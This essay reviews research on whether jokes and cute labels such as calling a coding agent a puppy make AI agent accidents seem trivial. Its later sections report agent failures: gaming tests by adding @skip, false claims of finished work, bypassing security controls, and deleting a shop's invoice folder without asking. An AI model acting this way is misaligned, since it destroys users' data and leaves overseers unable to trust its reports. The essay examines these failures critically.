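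In her third study, Schiro tried to change how funny people found a poster without changing the poster. All 178 students saw the "#YOLO" tombstone poster. Some then listed four reasons why it was serious, others listed four reasons why it was funny, and others listed two of each. Schiro then offered them information about real phone apps that discourage texting at the wheel. Of those who had listed only serious reasons, 68% chose to learn more, compared with 49% of the others. The two groups barely differed in their willingness to sign a pledge against texting and driving, at 31% and 33%.

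The gap between 68% and 49% is the largest effect on behaviour in Schiro's studies, but humour may not be the cause. Listing reasons why the poster was funny made it seem only slightly funnier, and made people like it less. Students who listed four reasons why the poster was serious had also just spent several minutes making the case against texting and driving. Schiro calls the conclusions of this study tentative. If those students persuaded themselves, a manager who sees the Biscuit post in the office chat could try the same approach by asking everyone to name one thing about it that should worry them.

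The fourth study compared funny adverts with heart-warming ones, which Schiro had chosen because an earlier group liked them equally. The 81 students rated the problem as less serious after a funny advert (5.03 against 5.55 out of 7) and reported less empathy (3.71 against 4.38), although both differences were at the edge of statistical significance. But the students did not find the funny adverts reliably funnier than the heart-warming ones (4.24 against 3.67), so something other than humour may explain the results. The study is also weak evidence on how funny adverts compare with plain warnings, because a heart-warming advert may raise concern by itself.

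Schiro pooled the four studies, which had 985 participants between them. The results below are on the same scale as correlations.

| What Schiro compared | Judged seriousness | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Humorous and non-humorous adverts, with nothing held constant | −0.04 (could be zero) | −0.06 (could be zero) |
| More and less funny adverts, with nothing held constant | 0.00 | +0.05 (could be zero) |
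| Presence of humour, with liking or funniness held constant | −0.07 | −0.05 (could be zero) |
| More and less funny adverts, with liking held constant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Adverts that people liked more and less | +0.40 | +0.46 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in judged seriousness associated with that factor. The share is about 0.5% for the presence of humour (−0.07), about 2% for funniness (−0.15), and 16% for liking.

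The first row is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to joke about an agent accident, because readers of a real post can like it, and the benefit of their liking it accompanies any harm from the humour. The estimate is −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.11 to +0.03, so a large harmful effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

The −0.15 is better evidence that trivialisation exists, but it may overstate the effect. If two people both give an advert 5 out of 7 for liking but only one found it funny, the other must have liked it for another reason, quite possibly because she cares about drunk driving and so rates it as serious. Comparing people at equal levels of liking could then make humour look harmful even if it did nothing. Schiro also points out that cause and effect may run the other way, since people who already think a problem is minor may find it easier to laugh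 at.

### Memes about penicillin, cartoons about AI

The funny and serious adverts in each pair differed in much more than humour. *Funny, Felt, Familiar* (Bunquin, 2025) controlled for other differences more closely by using the same script in every version. Its 610 participants, Americans aged 18 to 25, each watched one of three versions of a video about penicillin allergies that lasted under a minute. The first had stock footage and a voice-over. The second also showed the doctor who was speaking, and the third added reaction clips, sound effects, trending music and a hashtag.

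Viewers rated the meme-filled version funnier, at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for each of the others. Their perceived risk averaged 2.5 with the voice-over and 2.6 with either the doctor on screen or the memes, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Bunquin also reports that the memes indirectly lowered perceived risk by amusing people, with an effect of −0.04. This figure is hard to accept because an indirect effect is the product of its two steps, as in the tombstone calculation, and both of Bunquin's steps were positive. The memes increased amusement (0.57), and more amused viewers saw slightly more risk (0.12), so the indirect effect should be about +0.07. The three averages are safer evidence and show no sign that the memes made the allergy seem less risky.

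This result is encouraging for careful writers who want to add a few memes to an incident report. It is less relevant to the Biscuit puppy post, because Bunquin added jokes around an intact warning, while the post makes the accident itself the joke.

Bunquin's other study supports the idea that jokes spread. In a sample of 1,025 science videos on TikTok, humour was associated with more engagement, even after he controlled for differences between creators. The study does not show that humour caused the engagement, since creators may save jokes for subjects that would have been popular anyway.

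One experiment, run in October 2020, tested jokes about AI on 2,212 Americans. They saw a Twitter conversation that began with a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon, posting a cartoon about AI and self-driving cars. In different versions, the cartoon gave a machine human traits, satirised the technology, did both, or contained no joke. All three kinds of joke amused people more than the version without a joke, and the combination amused them most, but the choice of cartoon explained only about 1% of the variation in amusement.

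People who felt more amused also liked Dr. Devon more and were readier to call the conversation a legitimate source of scientific information, though the average legitimacy rating was only 3.4 out of 7. The researchers asked about the scientist and the post but not about how risky AI seemed, so the results cannot show whether the cartoons made the risks seem trivial. They do suggest that a developer can joke about an accident without losing credibility. However, the subject was AI in general, and no known experiment has varied the humour in a story about an AI system's failure.

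### "Just a joke"

Readers can ignore a funny warning even when they think the problem is serious. They may agree that losing 2,300 invoices would be terrible, but decide that the writer was only joking and not change their opinions about agents. Researchers call this message discounting and distinguish it from trivialisation, in which readers think the problem is minor.

People may discount a comic message less as time passes. Schiro recounts that Nabi and colleagues (2007) had people listen to either stand-up comedy or serious commentary on subjects such as gun control and drug legalisation. The two were about equally persuasive immediately afterwards, but a week later there was partial evidence that the comedy had become more persuasive. The proposed explanation is a sleeper effect, in which people remember the comedian's argument after forgetting why they dismissed it.

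If jokes about agents work like this, an experiment that questions readers immediately could miss part of the benefit. A developer might laugh at Biscuit on Monday, do nothing, and think of him the following week when her own agent offers to tidy a folder. But Nabi and colleagues did not directly test why the change happened, and unlike a comedy routine about gun control, the puppy post contains hardly any argument that could persuade readers over time. A week later, they may remember only that "agents are like puppies".

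A sleeper effect also depends on people taking in the serious content, and jokes can distract them from it. Schiro cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which humour reduced how much thought people gave to adverts. Jokes distract most when they are unrelated to the message. A funny photograph of a dog at the top of a report about file permissions would therefore be a poor choice, but a joke about the permissions themselves might do no harm.

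The target of the joke could matter too. Schiro suggests that teasing might establish a problem instead of trivialising it, and cites research in which young people's wish to avoid smoking depended more on social risks, such as ridicule, than on the risk of lung cancer. She did not test teasing. By the same reasoning, a joke that makes it embarrassing to run an agent without a backup might work better than one that makes the agent seem adorable, though it could also discourage people from admitting they have no backup.

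### From texting drivers to developers

A developer who reads about someone else's agent is more like Schiro's texting drivers than the restaurant managers. Both have a convenient habit that usually ends well, and both would have to change it themselves. In the tombstone study, the funny and serious posters left such drivers equally concerned. The results on redress, which are the clearest evidence against humour, therefore apply less to developers' own safeguards than to how vendors handle complaints.

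The adverts may still make humour look safer than it is. Each had a recognisable purpose, and the tombstones asked people not to text and drive and to sign a pledge. A joke about an agent often contains no advice. A reader briefly alarmed by "my test folder was production" has to work out what to do next, which is probably easier for an experienced developer than for a beginner.

The effect of a joke could also depend on what its audience already knows. Nearly everybody has heard that texting while driving is dangerous, so people had little to learn from either kind of poster. Many developers may not know that an agent's undo function can miss files deleted by shell commands. A joke that includes this fact could change their behaviour more than any of Schiro's adverts did, though it could also do more harm if it hides the fact.

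The action also differs, because a driver has to resist the phone on every journey, while a developer can set up a nightly backup in one afternoon and then forget about it. A short burst of concern might be enough for the backup, so it would matter less if the joke's effect faded. Such brief concern would be of little use for reading permission prompts carefully, which takes effort every time.

The effect of repeated exposure is a bigger gap in the evidence. Participants in the advert experiments saw a single advert, and most answered questions within minutes. Developers who spend time online may see dozens of jokes about agents in a month. A trivialising effect too small to detect after one joke could build up over many, or people could stop paying attention after the first few.

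The experiments also made people look at the message, whereas a developer can scroll past a dull incident report. Schiro concludes that funny adverts may be worthwhile because they reach more people, even though they persuade no better. If jokes about agents did as badly as in her least favourable result, 49% of a joke's readers would look for more information, compared with 68% of a plain report's readers. The joke would then need about 1.4 times as many readers (68 ÷ 49) to send the same number of people looking. The students in Milan got about 1.6 times as many likes for funny complaints as for serious ones. A readership advantage of that size would make up for the loss if the extra readers also used agents, but likes don't measure readership, and the two experiments had little in common.

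## Experiments on cute and human-like machines that fail

Calling the agent Biscuit makes the story funny, but it also makes the agent endearing. A developer could like her agent, forgive it for deleting the invoices and still take away its permission to delete anything else. Only removing the permission makes another accident less likely, and many experiments on cute or human-like machines measured either liking or forgiveness.

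### Liking a clumsy robot

The pratfall effect is psychologists' term for the finding that people become more attractive when they make a mistake. *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it extends to machines. A small humanoid robot interviewed 45 people, mostly students, then gave them Lego building tasks. With 21 of them it made eight mistakes, such as getting stuck on a word, failing to grip a piece and telling them to throw three blocks on the floor. All 21 either reacted visibly or mentioned the mistakes afterwards, and laughter was a typical reaction.

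Participants who met the robot that made mistakes rated its likeability 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 among those who met the faultless version. The two groups rated its intelligence about the same (3.33 and 3.23). The likeability result is fragile. If mistakes made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 4% of such experiments, and the researchers compared three ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. However, they had predicted the difference in likeability.

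Other experiments that Mirnig and colleagues review found drawbacks to robots' mistakes. In one, people enjoyed competing against a faulty robot more, but they thought it less competent and reliable, and they performed worse themselves. In an online survey, a service robot's mistake sharply lowered people's opinion of both the robot and the service. A mistake in a Lego game has no real consequences, whereas a service robot's mistake may leave a customer without what she ordered. Someone reading about Biscuit is closer to the Lego players, because the invoices belonged to somebody else.

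### Forgiving a cute one

The main evidence on cuteness comes from customer service. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, ran seven laboratory experiments on AI assistants for tourism and hospitality. They varied whether the assistant had a cute appearance, voice or way of speaking, and found that cuteness made customers more tolerant when the service failed. This was partly because customers felt tenderness towards the assistant and partly because cuteness changed how well they expected it to perform. The effect depended on how severe the failure was and whether customers were short of time.

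Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Calming the customers by AI*, compared whimsical cuteness in customer-service chatbots with cuteness based on "baby schema", the infant-like features that make adults want to care for something. Both kinds soothed customers after a failure. Both worked less well when the failure was severe, but the baby-like kind lost less of its effect.

This limit may not apply to people who only read about a failure. A deleted database is a severe failure for the person who lost the data, but a reader has lost nothing, and the joke may not mention the consequences. Cuteness might therefore make thousands of onlookers more forgiving even if it does little to calm the victim. This remains a guess, since none of these experiments compared victims with onlookers.

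A human-like appearance can also count against a machine. In *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021) showed 96 people pictures of service robots. The participants expected more warmth from the humanoid robots than from the others (4.54 against 3.36 out of 7), but not significantly more competence. In a later study, customers were more dissatisfied with inattentive or rude service from a humanoid robot than from a machine-like one. However, only the humanoid robots could win customers back with a sincere apology or an explanation.

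Coding agents also produce apologies, and several real incidents include their confessions. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. Some apologies only said "I'm sorry", some expressed sympathy, and some explained the mistake. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had given sexist career advice and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

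After the bicycle-shop deletion, an agent giving a sympathetic apology might say how stressful it must be to lose customers' invoices. In an explanatory apology, it might say that the folder's name suggested test data and that it never checked whether the live site used the folder. She could act on that explanation, if it is true. But the study measured which apology people liked better, not what they learned from it, and the chatbot then corrected the mistake in every scenario.

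Research on robots also favours explanations. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways to regain trust. But an explanation can restore trust without being useful. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances. By contrast, Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which accepting fault preserved more trust than shifting the blame. They also cite a study that may reconcile these findings, in which human-like machines regained more trust by blaming themselves and machine-like ones by blaming their surroundings. If so, Biscuit would regain the most trust by saying "my fault", which doesn't mention the approval setting.

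Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, have designed an experiment closer to comic framing. Participants will work with a simulated warehouse robot that makes a minor or a serious error and then offers a humorous or an ordinary apology. They expect humour to restore more trust than an ordinary apology after minor errors, but they expect this advantage to shrink or reverse after serious ones. They had not run the experiment when they published the plan in October 2026.

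### Letting it carry on

People who forgive a robot's mistakes may still stop using it. Choi and colleagues recount how the Henn-na Hotel in Japan "fired" Churi, a robot assistant that mistook snoring for a request and woke guests repeatedly at night. Mirnig and colleagues describe a service-robot survey in which compensation left people more satisfied with the service but hesitant to use the robot again.

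*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar split on construction-style tasks. After a scripted failure, an expressive apology made participants feel better about working with the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. After as few as two errors, participants became less willing to give it tasks again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as failures accumulated, and in which a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than it would have after a simpler repair.

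People can also lose trust in a machine and still follow it. Mirnig and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which a robot guided people out of danger. After the robot's first error, people's attitudes towards it worsened significantly, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people cooperate with a home robot that either worked properly or malfunctioned. Participants rated the faulty robot less trustworthy and less reliable, but the faults made no difference to how they performed the task. Asking developers how they feel about an agent is therefore a poor way to find out what they let it do.

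In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

| | Adviser that was always right | Adviser that was always wrong |
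|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded them 67% of the time | Persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants received no feedback | Persuaded them 38% of the time | Persuaded them 48% of the time |

People relied heavily on the advisers from the start and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Developers often see such evidence when a coding agent makes a mistake, because the program crashes or a test fails. The bicycle-shop deletion produced no such sign, so the developer might have noticed only when a customer asked for an invoice. A joke about someone else's agent could provide some of the missing evidence, though Jones and colleagues gave people feedback only on their own adviser.

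In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested "toddler", a label much like "puppy". Before planning a trip with a bot, participants read that it was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Another group got no description. Trained customer-support workers played the bots without knowing which description each participant had read, so the quality of the help didn't depend on the label.

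Before the conversation, people expected the bots named as a toddler and a teenager to be less usable than the two named as professionals (2.41 against 3.10 out of 5). Afterwards, they rated the toddler and teenager more usable (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using them (4.25 against 3.42). The researchers attribute this to contrast, because the bots with humble names had exceeded expectations. People were also most willing to cooperate with bots whose names suggested warmth and low competence, like the toddler.

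Nothing went wrong in these conversations, so they cannot show whether people more easily forgive an agent called a toddler. They do suggest how a humble name could make people less careful over time. If an agent called a puppy works well for two weeks, a developer may be more impressed than if it had been called an expert, and so may give it wider access.

### "Kevin made a mistake"

Names can also affect who gets blamed. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their team, and others that the author was a human employee called Alex.

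Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, which 23% of managers in the initial survey reported. The figures below are for these managers. The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager found with how many of the passages they flagged were errors.

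| Managers whose companies list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review, when asking unnecessarily had a cost | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

These managers found fewer errors themselves but more often wanted someone else to check the work. That may be a reasonable precaution in a company, but a developer working alone with Biscuit has nobody to pass the work to.

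The subgroup was small, with about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label, if it made up 23% of the final sample too. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, because the managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But Alex the human had been there just as long, and managers who checked his work showed no comparable drop in accuracy. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, gives the drop as 18% fewer errors found and omits that the figure applies only to this subgroup.

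The label had little effect on how much decision-making authority managers thought companies should give AI, but it seems to have changed how carefully some of them checked the work and whom they held responsible. With a coding agent, less careful checking could be enough to cause an accident, since the agent may already have enough access to delete the invoices.

One manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports. In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually becoming convinced that the errors are Steve's.

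However, people may blame a machine even when it has no name. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories in which one party gave an instruction and another carried out a hack. When the parties had medium agency, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking, whether human or AI. By that logic, many readers would blame the agent for the deleted invoices even in a plain report.

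*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the seemingly opposite prediction that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI system than with a colleague. Participants imagined approving loans with one or the other and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Both ideas could be right, since someone might feel more responsible alongside software than alongside a colleague, and then feel less responsible once the software has a name and a job title.

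### Would anyone give a puppy the keys?

Defenders of comparing AI agents to pets or interns can argue that the comparisons teach supervision. Most people know not to leave a puppy alone with food, even if they don't know what a sandbox is. Calling an agent a toddler suggests that it understands only part of what people tell it, and people would not normally give a toddler or a new intern the password to the customer database.

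Critics object that comparing an agent to a puppy creates false expectations. A puppy remembers being told off, grows attached to its owner and eventually learns not to chew shoes. Phil Rentier Digital argues in *LLMs Are Not Animals. Claude or ChatGPT Is Not Your Dog* that a language model has no memory between sessions, no motivation and no loyalty, and that assuming otherwise becomes dangerous once the model has administrator access. The post instead calls the model a "ghost", a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It describes an agent that was told to "clean up the duplicates" and deleted 40,000 rows, with no sense that this was irreversible. A developer can write a lesson into an agent's standing rules, but the agent won't remember a scolding the following week.

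Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) focuses on how wording such as "the AI decided" in public policy can hide the people responsible for choosing the system's data, thresholds and uses. It recommends naming whoever made each choice. Under this advice, the bicycle shop's "Biscuit ate the invoices" would become "I stored invoices in a test folder and let the agent delete files there".

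Another critic, the business professor Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, thinks the intern comparison makes people too cautious. He said it leads them to use AI in very constrained ways, and proposed imagining an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens his case that "intern" undersells their ability. But people who worry about deleted databases want constrained use, so his observation, which he did not test, also gives the comparison's defenders some support.

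The experiments only partly support the defenders' case. Khadpe and colleagues showed that describing a bot as a "toddler" lowers expectations, but they did not measure supervision, and the description made people more eager to use the bot. The intern comparison works only if people treat an agent's work as they would a junior colleague's. But Wiles and colleagues found that in companies that list AI agents on their organization charts, managers checked an AI employee's work less well than a human employee's. Perhaps people come to see the work as someone else's but don't get into the habit of checking it.

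The evidence for the critics' view is also mixed. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's own metaphors for AI, found that people who thought of it as a "friend" or an "assistant" trusted it more. This is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier words. There is also little sign that people literally believe chatbots have minds. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study averaged 2.39 out of 7 on a scale of how far they credited chatbots with things like intentions and feelings, and about two-thirds of their written comments stressed that chatbots lack human qualities. A developer can know that Biscuit is software and still talk about him as a dog, so the risk depends on whether talking that way changes what she does.

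A puppy may even be a better comparison than an employee for accountability, because people look to the owner when a puppy chews a guest's shoes, whereas they reasonably ask what an employee was thinking when he makes a mistake. Evidence that the label "AI employee" shifts responsibility away from managers therefore does not show that "puppy" would do the same. The effect of "puppy" probably depends on how the joke ends. With "Bad Biscuit", the blame falls on the dog, while with "who left Biscuit alone with the invoices?" it falls on the person who set the permissions. No known experiment has compared these two endings.

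### What was at stake

Few participants in these experiments had much to lose.

| Experiment | What went wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mirnig and colleagues | A robot repeated itself and fumbled a Lego piece | Liking |
| Lv and colleagues | An AI assistant failed a customer | Forgiveness, as tolerance of the failure |
| Zhang and colleagues | A product or service failed | Forgiveness, as reduced negative emotion |
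| Ashktorab and colleagues | A chatbot gave a wrong time, sexist advice or an invented reference | Preferred apology, anger, and trust in its next answer |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Nothing | Perceived usability and intention to keep using the bot |
| Jones and colleagues | An AI adviser argued for wrong answers | Continued reliance |
| Wiles and colleagues | Documents contained errors | Checking, blame and how much authority to give AI |

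Most participants were customers, students or people paid to take part online, and the managers were reviewing documents for a fictional company. None of the machines had administrator access to anything the participants owned. Developers who could lose their own work might be less forgiving. They are also more used to software that fails, which could lead them to restrict an agent sooner or to dismiss its failures more readily.

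Customers also have fewer choices than developers. A hotel guest can put up with Churi or complain, but cannot change what Churi responds to at night. A developer can use an agent every day through an account that cannot access the invoices, so wanting to keep using it does not show that she is careless. Wiles and colleagues came closest to measuring this choice when they asked managers how much authority AI should have, but none of the experiments let people keep a machine they liked and limit what it could access.

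## Studies of how developers and journalists talk about AI failures

The experiments on clumsy robots and polite chatbots measured reactions to failures that researchers staged. Forum posts show what developers joke about unprompted, and sometimes what advice they give each other. No known study has collected jokes about coding-agent accidents, but several have collected programmers' jokes, complaints about AI, or reports of agents going wrong.

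### Who programmers laugh at

Programmers joked about broken software long before agents existed. For *What Makes Programmers Laugh?*, Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues (2024) collected 139,718 submissions made between 2014 and 2022 to r/ProgrammerHumor, a Reddit forum with over three million members. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 800 by the theory of humour each one fitted. Superiority was the most common single label, at 30%. Incongruity, a clash between ideas that don't belong together, accounted for 19% of the images and 24% of the text posts. Relief accounted for 20% of the images and 9% of the text posts. Most of the rest fitted several theories or made no sense to the labellers.

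These labels are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two labellers scored 0.54 for images and 0.44 for text. A small change in wording could move a joke from one theory to another. For example, mocking a badly written bug report suggests superiority, while admitting to having written one suggests relief. The researchers labelled self-mocking jokes as both superiority and relief, and would have done the same with "my test folder was production".

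For *On Jokes and Boundaries*, Dorofeeva and Lammar (2025) gathered 401 memes about AI and machine learning in July 2025 from ProgrammerHumor.io, a site that collects memes from Reddit, Twitter and private chats. They chose 60 recent ones that combined a picture with text, were funny and expressed a view on the worth of AI work, and sorted them by theme. Many made fun of "vibe coders", people who build software by describing it to an AI model, for not understanding what they produce. Others were complaints that AI-written code takes so long to debug that it saves no time, or jokes that the code is bad because the models learned from human programmers.

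These memes often portrayed AI as a rival or an unwanted addition to the job. Dorofeeva and Lammar report no theme of AI as a pet and nothing about accidents or safeguards. This is weak evidence of how common puppy jokes are, because the sample could include a meme about a deleted database only if it also commented on the value of coding work.

Vibe-coder memes give programmers a fool to blame for agent accidents, and so a reason to think these accidents happen only to people who can't program.

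### Sarcasm about slop

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) studied complaints about "slop", low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. In September 2025 the researchers searched for the exact phrase "AI slop" on three Reddit forums for programmers and on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and ended up with 1,154 posts. They developed 14 codes for subject matter and one for sarcasm, which covered irony, mock enthusiasm and absurdity. Claude Code assigned the codes, then one of the researchers checked every label and changed 234.

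Of the 978 posts that received at least one code, 155 (16%) were sarcastic. One commenter called outsourced AI slop "the final boss", after the last enemy in a video game. Sarcasm appeared across all the themes, and Baltes and colleagues suggest from its prevalence that developers use humour to cope. But motives can't be inferred from prevalence alone. Posters may have wanted to cope, amuse strangers or win votes, and researchers would have to ask them to find out. When McGraw and colleagues asked Facebook users about their funny complaints, most said they had wanted to entertain.

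The subjects of the sarcasm are more informative than its frequency. It appeared most often alongside complaints about the limits of AI tools and "structural drivers", such as managers who demand speed and bug-bounty schemes that reward quantity. Here, at least, the sarcasm accompanied explanations of why the problem recurs, which readers need to recognise a systematic risk.

Slop may be easier to see as systematic than a deletion, though, because a reviewer can receive bad code every day, while readers usually learn of a deletion as one person's isolated incident. The search phrase also selected people who were already annoyed enough to say "slop".

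### The drunk colleague

Jokes seem rarer in developers' day-to-day work. Before a change enters a software project, someone usually reviews it, and agents now write some of the review comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 such comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 GitHub projects. Developers had marked about 71% of them as resolved. The researchers then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and sorted them by the developer's reply.

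The title of the paper by Cynthia and colleagues comes from a developer who rejected a suggestion with "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". They classed that reply as "dismissed as low-value", along with the humourless "Comment is not helpful". The category holds only 11 of the 470 discussions (2%). Far more often, developers explained that the code was that way on purpose (112 discussions) or that the agent was mistaken (67). In another 114, they accepted the suggestion but never closed the thread.

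The researchers did not code tone separately, and developers may have been sarcastic in other categories, so the 2% does not measure how often they joked. Still, someone who saw only the paper's funny title might wrongly think that developers mostly ridicule Copilot, when they resolved 73% of its comments.

This joke about a drunk colleague was also safe because the agent could only comment, and a person decided whether the code changed. It would be less amusing if the agent could delete the database.

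### Babysitting

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of failures by agents that act. It draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model flagged 4,367 of these as describing an agent that had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Compared with human labels, the model was nearly always right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

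The flagged posts contained 6,623 failures of 23 types. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done (10.3%). Taking a consequential step without asking, a category that fits the bicycle-shop deletion fairly well, made up 4.2%.

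Mittal and colleagues open their paper by paraphrasing a Reddit user who says, "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions," and complains that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The user means "babysit" as tedious supervision and doesn't suggest that the agent is adorable. Someone who talks like this is already watching the agent, unlike a developer who laughs at Biscuit and leaves the room, though neither has necessarily restricted what the agent can reach. Mittal and colleagues didn't count childcare words or jokes, so their study cannot show whether childcare language more often implies tedium or cuteness.

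Several of the paraphrased reports are funny without mentioning a pet or child. One reads, "Asked to make failing tests pass, it added @skip and won." The "@skip" marker makes the testing software ignore a test, so the joke includes the exact trick the agent used. A reader could search her own project for the same marker.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the failure types and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a type appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match).

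| What the agent did | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Gave in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattered or apologised too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The individual figures are imprecise because there were so few people per type. But anyone who learns about agents from forums, whether through jokes or plain reports, is likely to get a poor idea of which failures to expect.

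### Glue on pizza and the gullible user

In 2024, people enjoyed sharing AI answers that recommended gluing cheese to pizza or eating a small rock every day. Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that these answers were, in a sense, correct, because someone who asks an AI system how many rocks to eat already knows the answer and wants something funny to share.

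The joke still works only if somebody might have asked the question in earnest. According to Sarkar, everyone who shares it therefore imagines a gullible user who would believe the answer, and distances themselves from that user. Sarkar suspects that people also partly recognise themselves in the gullible user, because otherwise the laughter would turn into cruelty towards those who can't tell sense from nonsense.

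Sarkar criticizes researchers who present such answers as evidence that AI fails, but not the public or the press for enjoying them. Silly examples take up space in papers and talks that could have gone to real harms, and they make the real harms beside them look less serious, an effect Sarkar calls "the taint of frivolity". They also make the search for failures look like mischief, when more rigorous methods exist.

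Most of this does not carry over to agent accidents. The bicycle-shop developer wanted a clean folder, not an anecdote, and the accident had a real victim because the customers' invoices were gone. The worry about frivolity could still apply, such as to a talk on agent safety that opens with edible rocks and moves on to a deleted database. But Sarkar, whose essay is an argument rather than an experiment, doubts that such jokes distract the public from serious questions about AI, since so many people discuss those questions anyway. Sarkar does allow that people can use a famous blunder to dismiss a concern: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

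The collections of posts partly support Sarkar. The vibe coder in the memes closely resembles the gullible user, although vibe coders do exist. But sarcasm about slop mostly accompanied complaints about incentives and tools, and the drunk-colleague joke was about the agent, so developers can evidently mock AI without inventing a foolish user. Mockery also didn't stop developers from discussing practical responses to slop. Baltes and colleagues found countermeasures in 226 posts and sarcasm in 155, though it is impossible to tell how many posts would have included countermeasures if the discussion had been more serious.

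### In defence of ridicule

In *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*, the Belgrade ethnographers Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026) compare two public reactions to AI: fear that it will escape control and destroy humanity, and laughter at its mistakes. They gathered about fifty comic examples from Facebook, Instagram and lists of "AI fails". They argue that ridicule points to more plausible risks than fear does, because it concerns faults people already meet when they use AI. Jokes also spread quickly, which makes them efficient warnings.

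The best examples are of people who trusted AI and suffered for it. A lawyer cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and two American newspapers published a summer reading list containing books that did not exist. Unlike the people who got AI to recommend eating rocks, they were not looking for a funny answer, so jokes about them carry an obvious lesson about checking AI output. An agent deleting a customer database is more like the lawyer's case than the rock-eating one.

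Trifunović and colleagues also use the philosopher Noël Carroll's account of horror and comedy to explain how laughter can turn back into alarm. Carroll holds that a monster becomes funny once it no longer seems dangerous. A chatbot that invents facts is funny until someone relies on it, and then it is frightening again. For a developer, the change might come when she realises that her own agent has the same access as the one in the joke.

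The researchers conclude that ridicule steers society towards more careful use of AI, but they did not measure anyone's behaviour. Their comparison of ridicule with fear is also lopsided, because they searched for jokes with terms such as "AI fails" and for fears with terms such as "existential risk". This inevitably produced jokes about everyday errors and fears about catastrophe. Developers can also fear everyday failures, such as losing a database.

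Records of real failures are a better test of whether jokes point at plausible risks. Of the safety problems confirmed in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, 31% involved data loss, so jokes about deleted files reflect a real risk. Biscuit's "All tidy!" also reflects a real problem, since in 11% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

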